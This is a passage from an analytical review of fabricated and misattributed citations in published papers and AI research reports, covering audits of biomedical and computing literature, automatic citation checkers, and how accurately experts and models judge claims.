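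*LLM hallucinations in the wild* comes closest to measuring what share of fabricated references get past reviewers. The researchers compared 2,241 biology preprints, each with references they could not match to any known work, with the versions that journals later published. They estimate that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published versions. This may overstate how much reviewers miss, because some of the unmatched references are probably real works that the databases lack, and any preprint that journals rejected over its references would have no published version to compare. The figure could also be too low, because authors may have removed some of the other 14.7% without a reviewer's prompting.

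### The Lancet audit

The largest count of individual fabricated references was published in The Lancet in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues examined 2.47 million biomedical papers in the open-access archive PubMed Central, dated January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program labeled a reference fabricated only if it didn't match the record behind its identifier and its title was in none of four databases. A reference to a real paper with the wrong identifier counted as an ordinary error.

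The program checked 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. In 2023, one in 2,828 papers contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one paper in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it was one in 277.

Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, which are easy to overlook. But in one 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references that the program could check were invented. The invented references fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Still, one might expect a specialist to wonder about 18 unfamiliar papers in such a small field.

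The program's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 references may be real. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not estimate how many fabrications the program missed. It could have missed many, because it skipped the 23% of references that had no identifier. Invented papers have no identifiers of their own, so fabrications may be especially common among the skipped references.

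Readers don't seem to correct what reviewers miss. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remain uncorrected.

### Computing conferences

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) audited accepted papers from three machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and a computer security conference, USENIX Security. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the work doesn't exist or its author list is substantially wrong. A wrong year or venue didn't count. Usually under 1% of references were likely fabrications, but in 2025 about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had at least two. Some award-winning papers also contained likely fabrications.

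These results are only "likely" because they come from an automatic checker, RefChecker, which can flag sound references. Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested RefChecker on 104 references from three documents in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. It caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. The test was small, and it counted more kinds of error than the strict definition does. The strict definition probably removes many of these false alarms, but it may not remove all of them.

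In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report that their company, GPTZero, scanned 4,841 papers. They list 100 fabricated references that its staff confirmed by hand. Their page gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, and the higher figure would be 1.1% of the papers scanned. GPTZero sells this kind of check, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but its list is public and anyone can look up the references. The true number could easily be higher, since GPTZero's detector caught only 72% of the fake references in the test by Shi and colleagues.

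Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault and gave each a second category as well:

| Category | Main fault | Second fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | 1 | An invented paper on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Partial corruption | 27 | 3 | A real paper with two authors missing and another added |
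| Hijacked identifier | 4 | 29 | A working arXiv number that leads to a different paper |
| Placeholder | 2 | 4 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title | 1 | 63 | A title that suits the named author, who never wrote it |

Ansari concludes that reviewers missed these references because every one combined several kinds of deception. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because one person did all the sorting and assigned every reference a second category, and nearly any invented paper will have a plausible title. The count of hijacked identifiers is more useful. In about a third of cases, a reviewer who clicked the link would have reached a real paper and might have stopped checking.

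*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%) at three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. A program extracted about 742,000 references from 17,842 papers and looked for titles it could not match, but only among references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue. It flagged 2,950 papers, which the researchers checked by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if they found no such work, or if the closest work differed in at least two important details. These are minimum figures, because the program ignored most other references and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

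Their data also suggest that peer review filters out some papers with fabricated references. Of the public preprints submitted in the main round for ACL 2025, 30% had at least one suspicious reference, compared with 18% of the papers in the proceedings. But most suspicious references turn out to be real, few authors make their submissions public, and reviewers may have rejected the papers with suspicious references for other reasons.

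Fabricated references also appear at less prominent venues. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 in computing education research, most of them at the SIGCSE TS 2026 conference, where 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

### Did the reviewers look?

Reviewers might miss a fabricated reference because it is convincing or because they never read the reference list closely. The placeholders point to the second explanation, since spotting a name like "Firstname Lastname" takes no expertise. NeurIPS had told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, according to a statement quoted by Goldman (2026) in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. That instruction evidently did not require them to look up every reference.

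Some reviewers may notice a suspicious reference and say nothing. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and analysed 94 responses, and found that 44.4% of respondents chose to take no action on such references.

Reviewers may also never have seen some of these references, because most of the audits examined final versions and authors can change a paper after review. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPTZero found more than 50 fabricated references in papers still under review for ICLR 2026. Ansari notes that some of those papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10.

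Reviewers' misses must also be partly due to how convincing the fabricated references are. Sakai and colleagues argue that only someone who works very close to the cited topic would notice that a plausible paper doesn't exist. A marine biologist who studies fish, for example, might have no reason to doubt the 2021 paper on shaded eelgrass.

### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Papers | What counts | Result |
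|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet audit | Biomedical, early 2026 | Identifier leads elsewhere and no database has the title | 0.36% of papers |
| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | Biomedical, August 2025 | Rise in unmatched titles since before ChatGPT | 0.27% of references |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | No match or a partial match, confirmed by staff | 1.1% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | No such work or substantially wrong authors | About 5% of papers have two or more |
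| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | No such work or two important details wrong | 2.6% of papers |

The first two audits in the table both cover PubMed Central, but their rates differ by a factor of about 20, so the table doesn't show that computing researchers are about ten times as careless as biomedical ones. In late 2025 the Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which is 0.013% of references at about 39 checked references per paper. The second audit's rate was 0.27%. It included references without identifiers, and it estimated a total from the rise in unmatched titles instead of confirming individual cases. Its figure could therefore include some real works with badly garbled titles, while the Lancet figure leaves out many possible fabrications.

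The two NeurIPS audits differ in the same way. GPTZero listed only cases its staff had confirmed by hand, while Russinovich and colleagues counted every case their program rated as likely fabricated.

The reported rate also depends on whether one counts references or papers. Suppose 0.5% of references are fabricated and each paper has 40 references. If the fabrications are spread at random, about 18% of papers will contain at least one, but only about 2% will contain two or more.

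The increases over time are more trustworthy than the levels, because each audit applied one method to every year it covered. But part of an increase could come from new papers that the databases have not yet indexed.

### What a fabricated reference does not show

None of these audits can establish that a language model wrote a particular reference, though there is decent evidence that models caused much of the overall rise. The rise began after people started using them, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found more unmatched references in fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). But Topaz's team also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent papers. An honest author can also copy a fabricated reference. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent ACL paper about attacks on chatbots listed in Google Scholar,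 and more than one paper had cited it.

The origin of a single fabrication can be hard to trace. Ansari found one of the NeurIPS fabrications in an earlier preprint and suggests that a model learned it from there. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper are both called "NFL-BA" and describe the same technique, so it seems more likely that the preprint was an earlier version of the same paper. According to Ansari, later versions of the preprint corrected the reference, but the NeurIPS version still contained the fabrication.

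A fabricated reference doesn't show that a paper's findings are wrong. The NeurIPS board replied to GPTZero that the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) objects that this attitude means tolerating some fictional evidence, but it also tells a story that supports the board's account. Just before a deadline, a researcher gave a model a correct list of references to reformat, and the model added a paper that didn't exist.

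The board is right about papers whose main evidence is their own experiment or proof. If a paper reports a faster algorithm, one invented reference in the introduction probably doesn't affect the measured speed. The defence is much weaker for a literature review, because its findings come largely from the works it cites. In the Lancet audit, the fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Deep research reports also rely largely on cited works, so a fabricated reference in one of them can leave a claim with no evidence.

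### What conferences do about it

ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics. In November 2025 it said that it was already rejecting papers with such references without further review and would continue to do so. It checked submissions with a program that had "a significant false positive rate" (ICLR, 2026). For instance, the program flagged references to real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged submission, and authors could appeal. ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for breaking various rules, but it doesn't say how many of those had hallucinated references.

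ACL checked the final versions of papers it had already accepted for 2026, found more than 100 that cited non-existent works, and rejected them all. A program flagged the papers and senior organisers confirmed the flags, but ACL's statement doesn't include the number of false flags. ACL treats a fabricated reference as a breach of ethics whether a person or a model wrote it. Sakai and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the same conference, argue against immediate penalties because the error may have come from a database. They would rather give authors a tool to check references before submission.

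That tool would need to be better than most of the free ones. Badalova and Mayr tested five, and each wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound references. Because real fabrications are rare, even a much better tool would leave people with many false alarms to check. Sakai and colleagues checked 2,950 papers by hand and confirmed fabrications in only 295 (10%). Among papers with four or more suspicious references, they confirmed fabrications in 59 of 77 (77%). Organisers who checked only those 77 papers would have had far less to read, but they would have missed 236 of the 295 affected papers.

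## Does the cited source say what the model claims?

A reference can pass every existence check and still be misattributed, meaning that the work is real but does not say what the model cites it for. The program in Shi and colleagues' benchmark, subtitled "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", checks only the reference's details, so it would accept a real paper cited for the wrong thing. Catching that error takes more work, because someone has to obtain the source, find the right passage and judge whether it supports the claim.

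### Checking one citation

The checker first has to decide which sentences a citation covers, because a model may put a single citation at the end of a paragraph. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies such a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. This rule is reasonable, but if the citation was only for the last sentence, the earlier ones may look unsupported.

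The next step is to get the text, which may be behind a paywall. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, two AI agents searched for 102 articles that mention a particular weather pattern. They found 42 and 15 of them without a university library login, and 82 and 79 with one. One publisher's website refused automated requests from one of the agents, even for free articles. If nobody can open the source, the best label is "could not read", because the source may well support the claim. Audits differ in how they treat such sources. Onweller and colleagues count a paywalled page as a failed link, while Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, left out the 42% of cited web addresses whose content they could not retrieve.

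The checker then finds the relevant passage and copies it into the record so that someone else can review the decision. An automatic judge may see only part of the source. The judge in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) works from roughly 1,500 words of retrieved text per claim, so it could miss a qualification elsewhere in the paper.

A cited passage often supports a claim only in part. Suppose the (invented) paper by Lindqvist and colleagues shows that shaded eelgrass stores less sugar, but says only that this "may" make heatwaves more deadly. It supports half of the model's claim and weakly suggests the rest. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions for AI agents, an automatic judge found that 41% of DeepSeek-V4's real citations fully supported the claim, 46% partly did and 13% did not. The model's score is therefore either 41% or 87%, depending on whether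 partial support counts. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives 1 point for full support, 0 for partial and −1 for none, so the same citations would average 0.28.

A claim may also have several sources. One paper might show that cloudy water reduces the sugar in eelgrass roots, and another that plants with little sugar die in the heat. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* judges each source separately, so each would count as only partial support. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, also ask whether a claim's sources fully support it together. This is fairer to the model, but the checker must then decide whether the results can be combined, which may not be possible if the papers studied different species. Sometimes the report cites the supporting source elsewhere. The claim is then sound but its citation is wrong, so it makes sense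 to record the two separately.

Finally, a model may cite a review article for a result from someone else's experiment. The review does state the result, so the citation passes a simple test of support. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) reports that many researchers still count this as an error, partly because second-hand citations are often inaccurate. A checker who wants to know whether the claim is true should trace it from the review to the original paper. The expert in the earlier example about reward models found the mistake only by doing this.

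### A real paper cited for too much

The review by Baethge and Jergas is itself easy to overstate. Suppose a model cites it for this claim:

> One in six citations in medical papers does not support the claim it is attached to.

The paper exists and is free to read. Its abstract seems to confirm the claim. It describes a quotation error as a reference that does not support the authors' claim, and gives an error rate of 16.9%, or about one in six. A checker who read only the abstract would probably choose "Supported".

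The full text shows that the 16.9% includes much milder errors:

| Type of error | Meaning | Example | Share of quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | The source seriously misrepresented, or no support at all | A claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, citing sources that never mention the condition | 8.0% |
| Minor | A slip that does not undermine the claim | "42 patients" for 42 abscesses in 40 patients | 7.8% |
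| Secondary | A source cited for what it reports from another work | A review cited for the incidence of a disease | 5.3% |
| Any of these | | | 16.9% |

(The rows don't add up because different sets of studies reported each type.) Baethge and Jergas conclude that about one quotation in twelve or thirteen has no support in its source. The paper would support the claim that one in six contains some kind of error, but the model's claim roughly doubles the rate of serious errors. Under a three-level scheme, this would count as partial support. An automatic judge that read only the title and abstract, as the judges for *OpenBioRQ* did, could easily have missed the problem.

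### How often do people misquote their sources?

These rates are also the best available baseline for human authors, at least in medicine. They come from 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations published between 1984 and 2022. A quotation here is any claim attributed to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Deciding what counts as an error also takes judgement, and in the seven studies that measured agreement between raters, kappa averaged 0.73.

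Baethge and Jergas found no sign that quotation accuracy has improved over time, although their earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported a higher total error rate of 25.4%. Most of the difference comes from how the rates were calculated. Many studies count references instead of quotations, although authors often cite the same reference more than once. The 2025 review corrected for this by assuming an average of 1.56 quotations per reference. When Baethge and Jergas applied the same correction to the 28 studies in the 2015 review, its error rate fell to 17.0%.

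The correction may slightly understate authors' errors. The total error rate was 12.7% in the studies that needed the correction and 21.5% in those that did not.

### How often do models do it?

Fan and colleagues asked models questions about law, medicine, research and coding, with two follow-up questions each, and told them to cite sources for factual claims. Outside coding, they used an automatic judge to check separately whether each reference was correct and whether its content supported the claim. For example, one model wrote that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference was correct, but it didn't support the claim, because the answers to SimpleQA's questions don't change.

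On research questions, GPT-5.2 with web search failed the reference check on 6.4% of claims and the content check on 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 7.0% and 29.5%. Without search, both models failed the reference check on more than a quarter of claims and the content check on more than 70%. Searching fixed most of the bad references but left many unsupported claims. The gap between the two models on the content check may reflect the kinds of sources they cited rather than how accurately they used them. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers, and the models could not open PDF files directly.

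Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions that required several sources. GPT-5.4's links nearly always worked and about 94% of its citations led to relevant pages, but only 48% of its cited statements passed the fact check. Among the proprietary models, the pass rate ranged from 39% to 77%. These pass rates are probably too low, because the judge failed any statement it was uncertain about and checked each source separately.

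The same researchers found that more searching made the citations less reliable. As they raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, its pass rate fell from 79% to 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, which is plausible, but a longer search may also lead a model to make more detailed claims that are harder to support.

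Seo and colleagues collected answers from ten models to 11,200 questions posted on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. Of the 761,495 citations they could evaluate, 30.6% distorted the source or had no basis in it. Most citations either fully supported the claim or didn't support it at all. In *OpenBioRQ*, by contrast, partial support was common, although its judges may have chosen "partial" when the missing detail was in the body of the paper.

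| Audit | What the judge read | What counts as failure | Failure rate by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, research questions with search | Selected text from pages and PDFs | Content not grounded in the source | 30–52% |
| Onweller and colleagues, proprietary models | The cited web page | Contradicted, absent or uncertain | 23–61% |
| Seo and colleagues | The cited web page | Lowest two of five levels | 12–45% |
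| *OpenBioRQ* | Title and abstract | No support for the claim | 8–65%, depending also on the judge |

Medical answers seem to have the same problem. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that in SourceCheckup, a 2025 test of such answers, sources with working links did not always fully support the answer, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

### Do people agree with the automatic judges?

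Language models judged the claims behind all the rates in the table, so the rates are only as reliable as those judgments. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took around ten hours because they first had to understand the papers. The judge matched their agreed labels on the reference for 97.0% of claims and on the content for 87.9%, which fits the idea that it is harder to check whether a source supports a claim than whether the source exists. SAFE, the older checker that reads only search excerpts, matched 81.8% of the content labels.

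An agreement rate of 87.9% leaves considerable room for error. If the agreed labels are right and all the judge's mistakes go in one direction, the true failure rate could be as low as 17% or as high as 42% when the measured rate is 29.5%. The check also covered only one of the four subjects.

Hwang and colleagues found lower agreement when they compared an automatic judge with experts, most of them in computer science, on research reports. When both assessed the same claims, they agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation at least partly supported its claim, and 69% of the time on whether a claim's citations fully supported it. The judge was usually more lenient, so its scores for citations are probably higher than the experts' would be. Leaving out reports from one system, Elicit, raised agreement to 81% and 75%.

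Agreement was higher in two other audits. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers Chinese legal research reports, kappa between the judge and an expert was 0.82 for labels. It was 0.87 for scores, partly because "minor omission" and "consistent" receive the same score. Seo and colleagues compared their judge with the majority vote of three annotators on 200 examples for each type of label, and kappa was between 0.79 and 0.88.

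Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand but give no agreement rate, so it is hard to know how many of the failures they report are real.

### Are models worse than human authors?

Models probably miscite sources more often than people do, but we can't tell from these studies how much more often. Claude's 29.5% in Fan and colleagues' test is not comparable with the 16.9% for medical papers, because the human figure includes second-hand citations, which the test for models does not count as errors in themselves. Fan and colleagues also chose difficult questions, and half of the research questions came from little-cited papers.

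Major quotation errors are most comparable to the citations in *OpenBioRQ* that did not support their claims, because both concern biomedicine and both mostly involve sources that fail to back the claim at all. The rate for human authors is 8.0%. For the three models combined, it was 15.9% according to one automatic judge and 10.6% according to another. This suggests that the models did somewhat worse, but the judges were given only abstracts, so they may have rejected citations that the full text would support. For DeepSeek-V4 alone, the more lenient judge's rate was 7.6%, about the same as for human authors. Newer models than those in these audits may also do better.

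### When a supported citation misleads

A report can be inaccurate even if its sources support every claim. Suppose ten experiments have tested whether cloudy water makes eelgrass more vulnerable to heat, and only two found that it does. A report that cites just those two could pass every check and still mislead the reader. Huang and colleagues warn that a source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and a checker who reads only that source will usually not find out.

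This can happen without anyone choosing sources dishonestly. In the search for articles about the weather pattern, five AI tools together found 78% of those published from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, partly because they could not reach or search some of the older texts. A report based on those results would lean towards recent work, and checking its citations would not reveal the missing articles.

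The source may also be a poor authority on the subject. Seo and colleagues rated 27.1% of citations as unsuitable for the type of question, such as a personal blog cited in answer to a medical query. About a fifth of all citations had only this problem, so they would have passed a test of support alone. Models can also rank differently on support and suitability. Claude Haiku misrepresented fewer of its sources than GPT-5 (12.3% against 42.3%) but chose unsuitable ones more often (30.1% against 8.0%).

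### Claims without citations

Citation checks can also miss claims that have no citation. This gap is serious in research reports because a model's own conclusions often combine several sources and cite none of them. The claim that dredging was the main cause of Harle Bay's losses might well appear without a reference, since no page states it. Fan and colleagues' judge would skip that claim because it extracts only claims with a source.

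Suppose a report makes 20 claims and cites sources for 10 of them, and those sources fully support 9 of the 10. If the audit covers only cited claims, the report scores 90%. Deleting the citation for the cited claim that lacks full support would raise the score to 100% without making the report more accurate.

Hwang and colleagues avoid this with citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support. If the audit lists all 20 claims, citation recall is 45% with or without the tenth citation. Citation recall exposes missing evidence, but it counts both sound inferences and inventions as unsupported, because neither has a source. It also counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a failure, so a low score doesn't mean the report is inaccurate.

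## How often do experts judge claims in their own field correctly?

When a claim draws on several papers and cites none of them, a specialist usually has to check it, and the specialist's answer becomes the gold label. Few researchers have measured how often such labels are right. The most direct test is the DeepFact experiment, in which specialists working alone in their own fields correctly judged 60.8% of the items with known answers. This is good evidence that experts miss errors, but a poor estimate of their accuracy on an ordinary report.

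### Who the experts were

Huang and colleagues recruited their experts through universities and accepted only current PhD students who had published as first authors and reviewed papers in their area. They preferred students to professors because the senior researchers in their pilot knew the field broadly but often missed fine details. The experts worked in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Huang and colleagues don't state how many experts took part, but the test set contains 15 reports and each expert checked three, which implies five people. The experts earned about $30 an hour on average and had to pass a hidden accuracy check to receive full payment.

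Each expert wrote six research questions on narrow topics within an area where they had published. The questions had to require several sources and could not ask for opinions or predictions. Three AI systems (OpenAI's Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research and OpenDeepResearch) then wrote two reports each. From these six reports, the expert chose the three they felt most confident checking, one from each system. This should have made the experts more accurate than they would be on reports chosen for them.

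The researchers sampled about 40 claims from each report. They favoured claims central to its argument and oversampled claims that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. The experts labelled each claim and recorded whether they felt certain, confident or uncertain.

Huang and colleagues don't report the time spent on each claim, but it can be roughly estimated from their totals. The dataset took over 400 hours to build, including in-house annotators' work and three later rounds in which the experts reviewed AI verdicts. The unaided round took 65.5% of the time experts spent on the test set. If all 400 hours had gone into the 621 test claims, that round would have averaged about 25 minutes per claim, and the true average may well be lower. A hard claim can take hours to check, so some of the experts' mistakes may be due more to lack of time than lack of knowledge.

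### How the researchers built the hidden items

To plant realistic errors, Huang and colleagues first catalogued what had gone wrong in real reports. Their list has 22 types of error, grouped by the stage of research at which they occur:

| Stage | Types of error | Example from Harle Bay |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Wrong author, outdated source, omitted counter-evidence | Crediting the harbour board's survey to a university |
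| Analysing it | Distorted number, correlation treated as cause, two studies merged | Saying that low sugar killed the eelgrass when a survey only found the two together |
| Generalising from it | Missing condition, limited finding stated as a rule | Saying that eelgrass in cloudy water always dies in heatwaves |

They then altered sentences from the reports. One sentence described a study of 245 people learning a language with the app Duolingo. It said that grit, or perseverance in language learning, was among the factors associated with better listening scores, and that motivation and age also played roles. The altered version called grit the "primary factor" and said motivation and age had little influence.

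Someone can make such a change without knowing what determines listening scores, because they only need to confirm that the study does not support the new sentence. False items therefore take little work to produce, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a model makes when it misunderstands a paper.

For the true items, a language model and then a person checked that the cited source backed the claim. The experts later confirmed all but one of the 143 labels. This is reassuring, but the experts could see the intended answers, and it is easier to confirm an error than to find one.

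### What does 60.8% measure?

The experts labelled 87 of the 143 items correctly. Because 120 items contained planted errors and only 23 were sound, that total mostly reflects how many errors they caught. Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for sound and flawed items, but if the experts accepted all 23 sound claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors (53%). If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87 (73%).

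A 40% failure rate is serious for people checking reports on their own questions, but the rate depends on how many of the claims are unsupported, so it doesn't mean that 40% of expert labels are wrong. Only 27% of the test claims without planted errors were unsupported, and an expert who tends to accept claims will do much better on that mix. If the experts accepted 80% of the sound claims, they must have caught about 57% of the errors. At those rates, they would judge 74% of the claims without planted errors correctly. If they accepted every sound claim, that figure would be 87%.

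These estimates assume that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, which nobody has established. The sample also overrepresented doubtful claims, so a whole report probably contains a smaller share of errors, which would raise the experts' accuracy further.

The 60.8% is also imprecise because there were so few experts. Even if all 143 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about eight points either way, and judgements by the same person are not independent. The figure is better described as the experts' accuracy when working alone for a limited time than as a "60% ceiling", the term Huang and colleagues use, because the same experts reached 90.9% after reviewing AI verdicts.

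The experts had reported high confidence in their labels, so their confidence was a poor indicator of mistakes. A researcher who kept only the labels that experts felt sure about might still keep most of the mistakes.

### Doctors and planted errors

High overall accuracy can also hide missed errors. A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care physicians on a mix of correct and incorrect replies closer to everyday work. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* says each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit the drafts before sending them. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors.

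Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, so a physician who sent every draft unchanged would have handled 14 correctly, or 78%. One who fixed a single error and left the sound drafts alone would have scored 83% but still sent three drafts with errors to patients. The physicians were answering messages rather than labelling claims, so they may have read less suspiciously than an annotator would.

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) used a more balanced test, with clinical notes that were either correct or contained one planted error. In one note, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had collapsed was diagnosed with aortic stenosis, although his symptoms pointed to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Some notes came from medical exam questions with a wrong answer inserted. Others were real hospital notes that medical students altered so that the error contradicted at least two other parts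 of the note.

Two doctors checked 569 notes between them. One was right about whether a note contained an error 79.6% of the time, and the other 71.6%. About half the notes in the full test set contained errors, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%. This makes the doctors' figures easier to interpret than the 60.8% from DeepFact. But the notes covered several specialties, so the doctors were probably not always judging notes from their own specialty.

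The study also shows how much the mix of items matters. The language model o1-preview, from 2024, caught 95% of the errors but also flagged most of the sound notes. The table estimates how it and the two doctors would score if 84% of the notes contained errors, as in DeepFact's hidden items:

| Checker | Errors caught | Sound notes accepted | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy if 84% contain errors |
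|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | About 81% | About 78% | 80% | About 80% |
| Second doctor | About 71% | About 72% | 72% | About 71% |
| o1-preview | 95% | 38% | 67% | 86% |

The doctors' rates are approximate because calculating them requires assuming that the notes they checked had the same mix of errors as the full test set. Both doctors beat the model in the study, but with everyone's ability unchanged, the model would beat both of them on DeepFact's mix.

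An annotator can also give the correct label for the wrong reason. On the hospital notes, the first doctor correctly judged whether there was an error 76% of the time, but got both that judgment and the location of any error right only 42% of the time. In about a third of the notes, the doctor correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong sentence. All of these would count as successes in a test where the only answers are "supported" and "unsupported". Asking annotators to mark the words they object to, as Niwa and colleagues did, would expose many of them.

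### Can an outsider with a search engine replace an expert?

Experts miss many errors, but outsiders can do much worse. The best-known comparison comes from GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof". People who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they spent over 30 minutes on average and could search the web freely.

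Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. A common correction estimates the share of answers that people knew:

share known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

This gives 53% for the experts and 12% for the outsiders. On these questions, half an hour of searching evidently didn't make up for a lack of training. The result doesn't show how much searching helped, because there is no score for outsiders who could not search. The questions were also written to be hard to answer with a search engine. A claim in a research report often has a citation that leads to the right paper, so an outsider might do better there, at least at finding the evidence.

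The experts' score rises from 65% to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised later. They still disagreed with the answer key on about a quarter of the questions, and the key may be wrong in some of those cases.

Current language models score well above the experts. Most comparisons use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions chosen largely because experts had answered them correctly and most outsiders had not. LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 93% to 94% for the best models in June 2026, compared with 81.3% for the expert validators.

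Even that expert figure is probably too high, because the validators' own answers helped decide which questions entered the subset. OpenAI's group of PhD-level scholars scored just under 70% on Diamond, according to a press report that Human Progress reposted as *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65%, but that seems to be the score for the full set. The models score higher than all three figures.

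Checking a report differs from answering exam questions because the checker isn't given four options and may find conflicting evidence. Still, when a specialist and a current model disagree about an exam question of this kind, we can no longer safely assume that the specialist is right.

### How far does knowledge of the field go?

Checking a claim requires background knowledge as well as finding and reading sources. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested mainly background knowledge. They took abstracts from recent papers in the Journal of Neuroscience and made a second version of each with a substantially different result. The 171 neuroscientists who passed the study's checks picked the original from each pair 63.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

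Accuracy rose only slightly, to 66.2%, when the researchers counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on that item. The language models averaged 81.4%. This suggests that an expert who judges claims by whether they sound right will accept many false ones. However, the test measured prediction, and true results can be surprising, so a neuroscientist who chose the wrong abstract might easily have caught the error by reading the paper.

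In this study, people were more often right when they felt more confident. This is consistent with the high confidence of DeepFact's experts, because someone can be more accurate on the items they feel surest about and still overestimate their overall accuracy.

Even questions tailored to an expert's own area can be too hard. In the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in work with pathogens, expert biologists answered sets of questions matched to their individual areas. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), SecureBio says that a score of 31% exceeds the experts' median. The test is deliberately difficult, so this figure doesn't measure biologists' everyday judgement. But it does show that knowing annotators are "experts in the field" is little help in estimating their accuracy unless one also knows how hard the claims were.

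### Why second opinions are scarce

Few people may be qualified to give a second expert opinion on a narrow claim, since even a neighbouring specialism was often not close enough in the DeepFact pilot. Huang and colleagues add that expertise can go out of date. For example, someone who moved from retrieval to AI agents might not know the latest retrieval papers.

Perhaps a few dozen people have published on how shaded eelgrass stores energy, the topic of the claim about sugar and heatwaves. Some will have written the papers the claim relies on, others will have moved to different subjects, and the rest would have to spend hours on one report. A second expert for every DeepFact claim would also have roughly doubled the cost of the unaided round, already the most expensive part of the work. Huang and colleagues note that recent expert benchmarks typically use only one or two experts per item.

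The benefit of extra experts depends on how one combines their labels. Suppose each expert catches 57% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of sound claims, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Rule for flagging a claim | Errors caught | Sound claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One expert flags it | 57% | 20% |
| Either of two experts flags it | 82% | 36% |
| Both of two experts flag it | 32% | 4% |
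| At least two of three experts flag it | 60% | 10% |

A majority vote among three experts would halve the false alarms but catch hardly any more errors. Flagging a claim when either of two experts objects would catch far more errors, but it would also mean investigating many sound claims. In practice the gains would probably be smaller, because second annotators in the pilot often deferred to the first.

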